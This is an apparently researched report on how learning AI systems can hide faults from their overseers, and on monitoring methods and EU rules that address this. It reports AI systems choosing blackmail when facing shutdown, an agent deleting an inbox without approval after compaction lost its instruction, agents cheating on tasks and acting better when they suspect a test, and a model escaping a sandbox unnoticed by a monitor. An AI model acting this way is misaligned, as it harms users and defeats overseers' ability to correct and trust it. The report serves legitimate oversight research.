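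The results partly support the inference, because some behaviours that the training data did not test changed. But more than half of the combinations stayed within 5 points of the original even under supervised fine-tuning, so unconstrained behaviours do not always drift. A lack of excitation also cannot explain the gap between the two methods, since both used largely the same problems. Supervised fine-tuning took about twice as many steps at a learning rate two to four times higher, which may explain part of the gap.

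#### A penalty for leaving the original model

Elcock and colleagues also tried to hold the model close to its starting point by adding a second term to the quantity that supervised fine-tuning minimises:

loss = error on the worked solutions + β × divergence from the original model

The divergence compares the probabilities that the new and original models give to each possible next word, or part of a word:

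divergence = sum over options of new probability × log(new probability / original probability)

If the original model gives two options probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the new one gives them 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.15. If the two models agree, it is zero.

In tests on two of the models, the average change fell from 4.68 points without the penalty to 4.26 with β at 0.05, 3.80 at 0.10 and 2.29 at 0.50. The strongest penalty about halved the drift, but reinforcement learning still preserved the original behaviour better. Like leakage in an adaptive controller, the penalty has the drawback that it counteracts beneficial changes as well as harmful ones.

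The penalty compares the two models on maths and programming problems, so it protects refusals only indirectly. Reinforcement learning used a similar penalty with a β of just 0.005, so the penalty alone probably does not explain why that method changed so little.

#### Scores that recover during training

Elcock and colleagues also tested the models at intermediate points. Under supervised fine-tuning, some scores, such as sycophancy, worsened early and then partly recovered, while the models' internal representations moved steadily further from the original. An overseer who saw only the final score would underestimate how much the model had changed.

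This looks like absorption, but the evidence is thin. Further internal change is not necessarily a fault, and a recovered score may mean that the behaviour has improved. The researchers measured the distance between a network's internal activity for pairs of texts showing opposite behaviours, such as seeking power and not seeking it. Changes in this distance correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven concepts they examined, from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking.

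The study was also limited to small models, with one training run for each combination of model, method and data set. It measured corrigibility and power-seeking with two-option questions, but an agent may not act in line with the answers it picks. Engineers trained the models once, rather than letting them adapt in live use. Ordinary benchmarks detected the changes, so the study mainly shows degradation that a good set of tests would catch.

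### Correction that improves only the test

A more worrying case arises when developers respond to a failed test by training on examples that resemble it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic, Claude's developer. Some earlier Claude models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, including one in which an agent about to be shut down could blackmail the engineer responsible. The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well.

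Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples similar to the test cases reduced its rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger data set it fell to about 1%. However, Kutasov and colleagues report that training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

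Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases in each of 50 kinds of situation, and the test covers only one kind. Training that fixes only this kind reduces the test result from 20% to zero, but the model's overall rate falls only to 19.6%. After the training, the test is no longer a fair sample of the model's behaviour.

#### Reasons and principles

A less direct approach worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. These conversations look quite different from the tests because the assistant does not face the dilemma itself and uses no tools. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations improved test results as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the audit.

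The quality of the reasoning mattered. In the last step of writing the conversations, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate rose from about 1% to 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the material did not target blackmail.

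Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

This is the closest direct evidence that correcting a language model can hide a symptom without removing the underlying fault. Engineers chose the data and trained the models before release, so the experiments did not involve online adaptation. A company that automatically trained its deployed model on every incident its monitor flagged could produce the same effect faster, but the experiments did not test that.

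It is also unclear how long the better corrections last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains survived further reinforcement learning, but their training environments were aimed at harmlessness and so exercised the behaviour they wanted to preserve. In another project on automated alignment research, Anthropic notes that it did not test whether gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Training on ordinary use would be much closer to that untested case.

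### Rules lost from a summary

Like stored memory, a summary can change how a language model behaves while its weights stay the same. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent that works for hours fills this window with messages, files and results, so the software around the model replaces the history with a short summary, usually written by the model. Engineers call this compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent continues without that rule. Losing the rule is a fault because the design assumed the agent would know its instructions.

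In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, asked an agent built with OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026) reports in *Fortune* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, although the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Willison quotes Yue's explanation that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. The test inbox had evidently never subjected the instruction to compaction, so the earlier use had not shown that it could be lost.

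*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with an open model. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction (37%). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13, so keeping a rule in the context helps but does not guarantee that the agent will follow it.

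Wang and colleagues then inserted instructions of this kind into histories of about 100,000 tokens. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them. Instructions near the end of a history usually survived more often, and those about how to carry out a task survived least. With histories of 10,000 tokens, the best result was about 90%. When a small separate model collected these instructions from users' messages and added them to the summary, more than 90% survived in the 100,000-token histories.

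#### Testing whether the missing rule is the cause

Long histories can make models less reliable in other ways, so the violations might not be due to the missing rule. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the two explanations by comparing full histories with summaries that kept the rules and summaries that omitted them. Agents lost control 87% of the time when the summary omitted the rules, and never in the other two conditions. The experiment used four task areas chosen because they often produced failures, so 87% is not an estimate of the normal rate.

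In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found the same pattern in seven models. Each model received a rule, did some harmless tasks and then received a request to do something the rule prohibited. No model complied while the rule was in view, but after compaction they complied 30% of the time. In an analysis of five of the models, there were no violations when the summary kept the rule, and the violation rate was 38% when it did not.

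How often the rules were broken depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek-V4. A safety test of the acting model alone would miss this fault, because it comes from the model that wrote the summaries.

Compaction raised violations by 50 points for local company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not reading secret keys. The models had largely learned the general norms in training, but the local rules existed only in the context. Standard safety tests mostly cover general norms, so they would miss most of this increase.

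Chen used very short summaries, which made the loss worse. When the summary word limit was raised from 15 to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%. Compaction raised violations by 45 points when the rule was a memory entry, but did not raise them when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that the software did not compact.

### Task scores that hold while rules disappear

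These experiments tested directly for the missing rules, but an overseer is more likely to watch whether the agent finishes its work, and that can look normal even when rules are missing. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents long tasks such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. They varied how full the context could get before compaction. The GPT models had 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest limit and two or fewer at the highest. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every limit.

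The program-rebuilding task also had three rules against cheating. The agent could not copy the original program or use the internet, and its own version had to be original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the fifteenth 2.41, even though the request for a summary explicitly called for constraints that should persist. The loss builds up because each summary is based on the last one, and nothing restores a dropped rule. The average number of missing rules per summary ranged from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

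The scores stayed steady for two reasons. When a summary lost details about the work, the agent could compensate by rereading its own files. It could not compensate for the lost rules, which were in no file, but the scores did not measure the effect of losing them.

GPT-5.3-Codex did not compensate fully for frequent compaction. It scored 0.38 on reproducing papers when compaction was most frequent and about 0.60 when it was less frequent, so the loss was visible in its score. The missing rules also do not explain the cheating that Salle and colleagues observed, because it began before the first compaction. The cheating may have caused some of the rules to go missing, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it.

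They also examined 44 real programming sessions in which users had given 269 instructions. The next summary kept 81% of them, compared with 17% in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. The two figures measure different situations, because those experiments used different models and mostly added a single instruction to a long history on other subjects. But the same kinds of instruction were more likely to be lost in both. In the real sessions, summaries dropped 6% of requirements for what to build, 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone.

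### Memory and long interactions

Many agents also keep standing instructions in memory files, which software may shorten as they grow. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) describes a measure that hides the resulting loss. With a checking step switched off, one method appeared to keep every constraint but had dropped an average of 57% of those it should have kept. The same classifier determines which constraints the method protects and which the measure counts, so any it misses are left out of the score. If a file contains ten rules and the classifier recognises four, a method that keeps those four scores 4 out of 4 even if the other six are gone.

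Evidence about slower changes over months of use is much weaker. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% for teams of agents and proposes an index for tracking such changes. All of the paper's figures come from simulated workflows rather than deployed agents, so they depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how often real agents drift.

One of Rath's proposed remedies is to summarise an agent's history regularly, which would reduce drift by 52% according to the simulation. In the measurements above, however, the same operation removed the rules. A simulation cannot show this loss unless it represents rules in the context separately.

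Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) also address the concern that a chain of components can lose information while each one reports success. In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, they propose measuring how strongly each message influences the next. Their conversation logs contained no known faults, so they could not test whether the measures would detect one.

### How much of this is absorption

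Most of the measured change is degradation rather than absorption. It went unnoticed, or could have, because the usual signal did not cover the behaviour that got worse. The clearest example of absorption is training on cases similar to those in the test, where the correction made the test less informative.

| Change | Usual signal | Separate check | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on maths or programming (Elcock and colleagues) | task performance improves | safety, factuality and other scores shift | degradation |
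| Training on test-like dilemmas (Kutasov and colleagues) | the test improves | audits do not | absorption |
| Compaction loses task details (Salle and colleagues) | scores mostly hold | the agent can reread its files | compensation |
| Compaction loses rules (Chen; Wang and colleagues) | the task continues | the agent breaks rules it had followed | degradation |
| A classifier misses rules in memory (*The Compaction Cliff*) | recall looks perfect | more than half the rules are missing | concealment |

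None of these experiments followed a language model whose weights kept changing in live use, so it is unknown how common absorption is in such systems. The closest case is Cursor's Composer, with its invalid tool calls.

A test would catch the degradation only if it matched the system in use. Safety tests usually begin with an empty context and clear instructions, whereas the inbox agent failed deep into a long session, after compaction had summarized its instructions. To catch such a failure, an overseer would have to run the test after compaction, with the same software and the same model writing the summary, and include the local rules the agent is supposed to follow.

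## Ways to keep faults visible

Adaptation masks a fault's effect on particular signals, so overseers can look for a signal that the adaptation does not affect, or slow the adaptation enough for their existing alarms to detect the fault. No single method covers every kind of fault, and each takes computing time or staff time, or reduces the benefit of adapting.

### Watching the adaptation itself

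Engineers can chart a controller's parameters as well as its output. Overseers can do something similar with a language model if they have access to its internal activity. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters while the models learned from new data. The researchers were looking for emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

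They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the original model some instructions that expressed it and others that contradicted it. The difference in the model's average internal activity gave them a direction for that trait. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and calculated how far it had moved along each direction:

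movement = (average activity now − average activity at the start) · direction

Suppose the internal activity consists of only two numbers and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the average moves from (5, 5) to (6, 3), the change is (1, −2) and the movement is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1. The models' real activity consists of thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

A single combination of the seven traits explained 78.6% of the variation in movement between training runs. Models moved along this axis towards less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. An alarm based on distance along the axis could be triggered falsely, because harmless training also moves a model. Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and separately on harmless answers to the same questions. In two of the four models, the harmless answers caused 65% and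 72% as much movement as the dangerous ones. At most 0.46% of responses were misaligned after the harmless training, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after the dangerous training.

The pattern across all seven directions was much more informative. For each model, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts the share of misaligned responses, and set an alarm at 6%. They then tested several signals on 468 intermediate versions from training runs on new data sets.

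| What the alarm read | Dangerous versions missed | Safe versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All seven directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| The main axis alone | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total size of the internal change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training error | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The alarm gave little advance warning. In 16 of 24 runs that became dangerous, it sounded at the same check where the behaviour crossed the limit. It sounded earlier in four runs and later in the other four. Its main use is to help overseers decide when to run more resource-intensive behavioural tests.

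The alarm's main drawback is that engineers must calibrate it by deliberately training harmful versions of the model and testing their behaviour. When the calibration data left out both the harmful-advice sets and the extreme-sports set, the alarm missed 68% of dangerous versions. It also missed every dangerous version of a larger Qwen model until the researchers recalibrated the alarm, which reduced the share missed to 16.4%.

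For systems already in use, a more serious weakness is that the method became unreliable when the starting model was already misaligned, and recalibration did not fix this, so an overseer who starts monitoring after a fault has developed may miss it. The experiments also covered only supervised fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to reinforcement learning from live feedback, which Cursor uses.

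### Keeping a fixed reference

Overseers can keep a frozen copy of the model from launch and run it on the same inputs as the live model. Only the overseers see the copy's answers, so users do not lose accuracy as they would if the deployed model were static. If the copy's errors rise while the live model stays accurate, adaptation is probably compensating for a change. If the live model gets worse while the copy stays accurate, the adaptation itself is probably at fault.

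The copy becomes less useful for detecting new faults as the world changes, because its own errors obscure them. Suppose it misclassifies 5% of images at launch, but 30% two years later because the factory now makes different products. A damaged lens that makes one image in ten unreadable can only spoil answers that would have been right, so it would add 9.5 points to the error rate at launch but only 7 points two years later. Over the same period, the standard deviation of the error rate measured on 1,000 labelled images doubles from 0.7 points to 1.4. The damage would therefore raise the measured error rate by about 14 standard deviations at launch, but by only about five two years later.

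Replacing the copy with a newer one solves this, but the newer copy may include a fault that the live model has already learned. Overseers can compromise by keeping copies of several ages. If the live model disagrees with the launch copy but agrees with last quarter's, the change happened before last quarter's copy was made. Each copy is another model to run, but overseers can reduce the compute needed by running the copies on only a sample of inputs.

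#### A frozen encoder

*LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) monitors the data with an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers describing its content. The method scores how similar each new batch of images is to a store of recent ones. A cumulative-sum alarm, like the one that the adaptive forest defeated, then adds up any shortfalls from the usual recent similarity. The deployed model's recovery does not affect these scores, because the encoder's weights are frozen and it does not learn from the stream. The alarm also needs no labels.

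However, the store contains only recent images, and the alarm resets its baseline whenever it detects a shift, so a slow enough fault could become part of the baseline. Yuan and colleagues found that small encoders detected abrupt changes well, but on a data set with gradual changes in appearance, only the largest encoder, with 6.7 billion parameters, detected every change without delay. A second store of images from launch, never updated, would give the alarm a fixed reference, although it would become outdated, as a frozen copy does.

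LargeMonitor also uses a model that can read images to classify the cause of each shift, for example as a new kind of object, a change of style or corrupted images. The system can then learn less from corrupted images, which could keep it from adapting to a damaged camera's output.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the large models need a lot of memory and cause delays. Because the encoder receives only the inputs, it also cannot detect a fault inside the deployed model or a change in what the correct answers are.

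#### A group shielded from the system

When a model changes the outcomes it learns from, neither a frozen copy nor an encoder can show what would have happened without the model. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) suggests withholding a risk score from a random group of people, as a clinical trial withholds a treatment. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues developed the idea in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2022).

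Their example is a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, so a model retrained on all the records would underestimate these women's risk, as with the sepsis warnings. For women in the shielded group, doctors follow best practice without calculating a score. Engineers then train the next version on this group alone. They cannot instead use the records of women who received a score but no aspirin, because the score may have influenced the decision not to give it.

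Women in the shielded group are more likely to miss out on aspirin that would have helped them. A small group harms fewer people in this way but makes the next model less accurate for everyone else. For example, suppose that each shielded person loses 1 unit of benefit and that everyone else loses 400/n units, where n is the size of the group. In a population of N people, the total loss is:

n + (N − n) × 400/n

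With 10,000 people, the loss is 8,100 for a group of 500, 3,600 for a group of 2,000 and 5,400 for a group of 5,000. The best size is 2,000, or 20% of the population. With a million people, the best size is 20,000, or 2%.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, repeatedly updating a model with a shielded group can keep total harm growing no faster than N to the power 2/3, where N is the number of people. At that rate, a population a hundred times larger has about 22 times the harm. If the model has a lasting bias, the harm is a hundred times greater, because the bias affects people throughout the population. The researchers conclude that shielding no one can be the less ethical choice, because it spreads the inaccuracy to everyone. That argument is weaker in a small population or where missing an intervention could be fatal. Doctors may also apply what they have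 learned from the scores to shielded patients, which would make the group a less reliable reference.

### Repeating calibrated behavioural tests

An overseer without access to a model's internals can ask it the same questions after each update and compare the answers, but it is hard to tell how much of a difference is noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies methods from laboratory measurement to this problem. The paper uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown.

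Two of the three tests cover self-interest and acceptance of oversight. Each test has 30 questions, each worded six ways, and every model answers all 180 versions twice. A separate language model judges whether each answer is aligned.

The null test compares two sets of answers from the same model, so the true difference is zero. The two sets typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest. The statistical test gave a false positive in 2 of 40 cases, as expected with a 5% error rate.

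Kaplan had the judge score 600 answers a second time to separate the judge's errors from changes in the model, and the judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The null test includes randomness from both the model and the judge, so subtracting the judge's share leaves the model's share. The judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons, and the model's randomness accounted for most of the rest. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better judge would.

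A judge that is always too lenient has little effect on a comparison between two versions of a model, because its bias affects both and mostly cancels out. This is true only if the same judge scores both versions. Kaplan recommends keeping every answer, which would let a new judge rescore the old ones.

The smallest change that the test can detect 80% of the time is:

2.8 × standard error of the difference

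A test with a 5% false alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 limit false alarms and 0.84 provide the 80% chance of detection. For self-interest, 2.8 standard errors came to about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave aligned answers, and 6.5 to 11 points in models with more varied answers. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. Detecting a 5-point change in the models with more varied answers would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30.

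#### A change that reasoning hides

Kaplan then trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. Qwen3.5-9B is a small open model that can reason in writing before it answers. He measured the change in aligned answers on self-interest relative to the same model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training data | Change with reasoning on, in points | Change with reasoning off, in points |
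|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

Overseers need to test models with reasoning both on and off, because reasoning can hide faults. The model trained on 75% harmful advice looked unchanged with reasoning on, but the damage was obvious with it off. In a related experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the change at 75% from 21 points to 5. Kaplan found little sign of bad intentions in the reasoning, so the model did not appear to be deceiving anyone. The reasoning seems to compensate for the changed weights until an operator turns it off to save money.

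The model's internal activity shifted steadily as the share of harmful content rose, even when its answers with reasoning on did not. But correct advice alone shifted the reading for power-seeking about twice as much as adding harmful content then did. This supports the earlier finding that a shift by itself is a poor warning sign.

Averaging scores can also hide a change in one kind of behaviour. In a preliminary run across seven kinds, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. Kaplan tested two small models he had deliberately changed, so the experiments do not show how often real updates cause such drift.

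### Planting test cases

Overseers can slip planned test cases, which are inputs with known correct responses, into a deployed model's live use, much as control engineers use test signals. A test case could be an invented fraudulent payment or a request that an assistant should refuse. If the model fails 5% of such cases, overseers who run 60 of them have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If only one ordinary conversation in 10,000 posed the same test, they would have to check about 600,000 conversations for the same chance.

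The deployed model must not learn from the planned cases, or it may improve only on those cases, as Claude did when Anthropic trained it on test-like dilemmas. Staff also have to keep writing new cases and make sure invented payments don't end up in the accounts.

Planned test cases can test the alarm as well as the model, which partly answers Bainbridge's question about who would notice a faulty alarm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested monitors this way. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from a simulation in which researchers asked models to break out of a restricted computing environment while a monitor checked their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the least protected environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.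 It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

#### When the model suspects a test

A boiler responds to a test signal as it would to any other input, but a language model may recognise a test and behave differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

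The 96% figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of runs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure that comes closer to measuring changes in behaviour. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its own audits, it linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier Claude models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

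In an informal experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative.

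Suppose a model cheated in 34% of the cases it took for real use and 7% of those it took for tests, and recognised 96% of the planned cases as tests. Overseers would measure a cheating rate of 8%, less than a quarter of the real one. This invented example combines figures from two models and treats suspicion as recognition, so it is closer to a worst case than an estimate. Comparisons between versions would still be useful if awareness of being tested stayed constant, but if it rises from one version to the next, as it did in Anthropic's audits, the measured rate can fall even though behaviour in real use has not improved.

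A model can also mistake real use for a test. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people during an AISI security evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in re-creations of the incident, the model often reasoned, without a valid basis, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. A failed test is therefore strong evidence that a model has a fault, stronger than the evidence a passed test gives that it has none.

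Planned cases are still worthwhile, especially for catching drift that is not deliberately hidden. Kaplan's questions looked very much like tests, but the most test-like ones showed no less drift than the others. Overseers can make cases harder to recognise by adapting real requests and placing them late in long sessions. AISI's evidence comes from dedicated evaluations, so it does not establish how often a model would recognise a single planned case among thousands of ordinary requests. Image classifiers and forecasting models are much less likely to recognise planned cases, which for them come closer to an engineer's test signal.

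### Slowing the adaptation

An alarm has more time to detect a fault if the model learns in batches. Between updates, the model is frozen and its errors persist. Consider the cumulative-sum alarm from the adaptive classifiers, with a threshold λ and a tolerance δ. If the error rate jumps just after an update, the smallest jump that the alarm can expect to catch before the next one is:

Δe = δ + λ/B

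where B is the number of labelled items between updates. With λ = 50 and δ = 0.01, a batch of 500 items allows the alarm to catch jumps of 0.11 or more, and a batch of 2,000 allows it to catch jumps of 0.035. Users pay for the delay. With the larger batch, a jump of 0.03 would cause about 60 extra errors without setting off the alarm, whereas a fast learner might have corrected it much sooner. An alarm that compares windows of recent errors can also react before the learner recovers, which reduces the need for large batches.

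#### Approval gates

At an approval gate, a new version must pass a comparison before it replaces the old one. The choice of baseline matters a great deal. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied "bio-creep", a gradual decline over a series of approved changes. The term comes from drug trials in which each new drug may be slightly worse than the last.

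A basic approval rule accepts a new version if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a fixed margin worse on any other. Suppose the margin is 1 point. The first update raises the share of sick patients the model detects by 0.1 points but lowers the share of healthy patients it correctly clears by 1 point. The second update does the reverse. Both pass if the rule compares each version only with the one before, but together they make both measures 0.9 points worse. After ten updates that alternate in this way, both measures are 4.5 points worse.

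Comparing every version with the original would block the second update. But if the model improves from 80% to 90% accuracy, a later version could fall back almost to 80% and still pass. Feng and colleagues therefore propose comparing new versions with earlier approved ones as well as the current one, while limiting the expected number of bad approvals across the series. In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under the simple policies. The stricter policies controlled it without blocking many useful updates.

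The simulations assumed that the patients and the source of the data stayed the same. If the population changes, an old version's past score is no longer a fair standard, so engineers have to run both versions on current data. Gates also take time, and they depend on tests that cover the relevant behaviour. OpenAI lacked such tests for sycophancy in GPT-4o.

#### Rollback

Rolling back to an earlier version limits the damage when a bad version is released. Engineers need to keep the old weights, memory, settings and surrounding software, and to know which version to restore. A company that releases a version every five hours produces 144 in a month. If a fault appeared in one of them and remained in all the later ones, testing the middle version and repeatedly halving the range would find where it began in about eight tests. A fault that develops gradually has no clear starting point. If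 the world has changed instead of the model, an older version may perform even worse.

### Illustration: one gradual fault under different measures

This example is invented, and its dates depend on the assumptions in the table. An online shop's assistant is supposed to check a customer's identity before it changes a delivery address. At launch, it skips the check in 2% of cases. Customers dislike the check, and the shop updates the assistant weekly using their ratings, so the assistant skips it in 3% of cases after one week, 4% after two and 28% after six months. Customers make the same kinds of request throughout, and their ratings improve slightly.

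| Measure | Assumption | When it reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' ratings | higher when the assistant skips the check | never |
| Internal readings | alarm at a rise of 6 points, calibrated on similar failures | about week 6 |
| Frozen launch copy on the same requests | can detect a difference of 5 points each week | week 5 |
| Frozen encoder | reads only the requests | never |
| Shielded group that keeps the launch version | needs a difference of 10 points, and fraud reports arrive eight weeks late | week 18 |
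| Behavioural test every four weeks, compared with launch | smallest detectable change of 6.5 points | 40% chance in week 4, 93% in week 8 |
| 50 planned cases a week | alarm at five failures in one week | even chance by week 5 |
| The same planned cases, with four in five recognised | the assistant always makes the check when it recognises a test | even chance by week 24 |
| Weekly gate, compared with the previous version | margin of 2 points | never |
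| Weekly gate, compared with the best earlier version | margin of 2 points | week 3 |
| Updates and gate every four weeks, compared with the previous version | margin of 2 points, same overall drift | week 4 |

The weekly gate that uses the best earlier version reacts first and stops the faulty update before customers receive it. But the table assumes that the gates measure perfectly. Reliably detecting a 1-point difference in a model as variable as Kaplan's with reasoning off would take nearly 1,300 questions, each in several wordings. The planned cases need only 50 requests a week and would cause a false alarm about once in six years, but they lose most of their value if the assistant recognises them.

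Updating every four weeks helps the simplest gate because four weeks of drift arrive in one step that exceeds the margin. The shop would also have to wait up to four weeks for useful improvements.

The order would change with a different fault. Suppose the assistant stayed the same but criminals began sending a new kind of message that made it skip the check. The frozen encoder might raise an alarm within days if the messages were numerous and different enough. The launch copy would also skip the check, so comparing the two versions would not reveal the fault. Updates would keep passing a gate until someone added the new messages to its tests.

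## Rules for AI systems that keep learning

A regulator's approval rests on tests of one version of a product, and a product that keeps learning soon differs from that version. Under both European AI law and American medical device law, the manufacturer can declare in advance how the product may change, and changes within those limits need no new approval. These limits can stop a product from getting worse, but they may not reveal a fault that adaptation has compensated for, because the product still performs as declared.

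### When the European rules apply

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include AI for uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of these requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

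| Provision | Subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | accuracy, robustness and feedback loops | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 43 | new assessment after a major change | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 72 | monitoring after sale | 2 August 2026 |

According to the National Law Review, the regulated products include medical devices. Articles 43 and 72 kept their original date, but they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have been postponed. Both articles will therefore have little practical effect before December 2027.

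The European Union exempts a high-risk system from its requirements if the system is already on the market when they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption does not mention learning from use. If such learning does not count as a significant design change, a recruitment system first sold in November 2027 could keep learning for years without having to meet Article 15.

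### A duty to limit feedback loops

Under *Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, companies developing high-risk systems that continue to learn must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

The duty fits the hospital models whose warnings altered the records used to retrain them. But it concerns how companies build a system and does not specify how they should look for a feedback loop. A company could use a group of patients shielded from the model's influence, or it could correct the training data with an estimate of that influence. If the estimate were wrong, the fault would remain hidden.

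Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and to be as resilient as possible to faults. A classifier that adapts to a failing sensor meets both requirements. The article doesn't require anyone to report the failing sensor, so it encourages systems to compensate for faults without making the compensation visible. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, but Article 15 has no such requirement.

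### Changes declared in advance

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory note to the Act, confirms that this exception covers automatic adaptation. The Commission's online copy of Article 43 does not yet include the July 2026 amendments.

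*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, points out that providers can choose the scope of the first assessment. A wider scope means fewer new assessments later. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, Article 43 also lets providers carry out the assessment without an outside body, so the company that benefits from a wide scope can both set it and check it.

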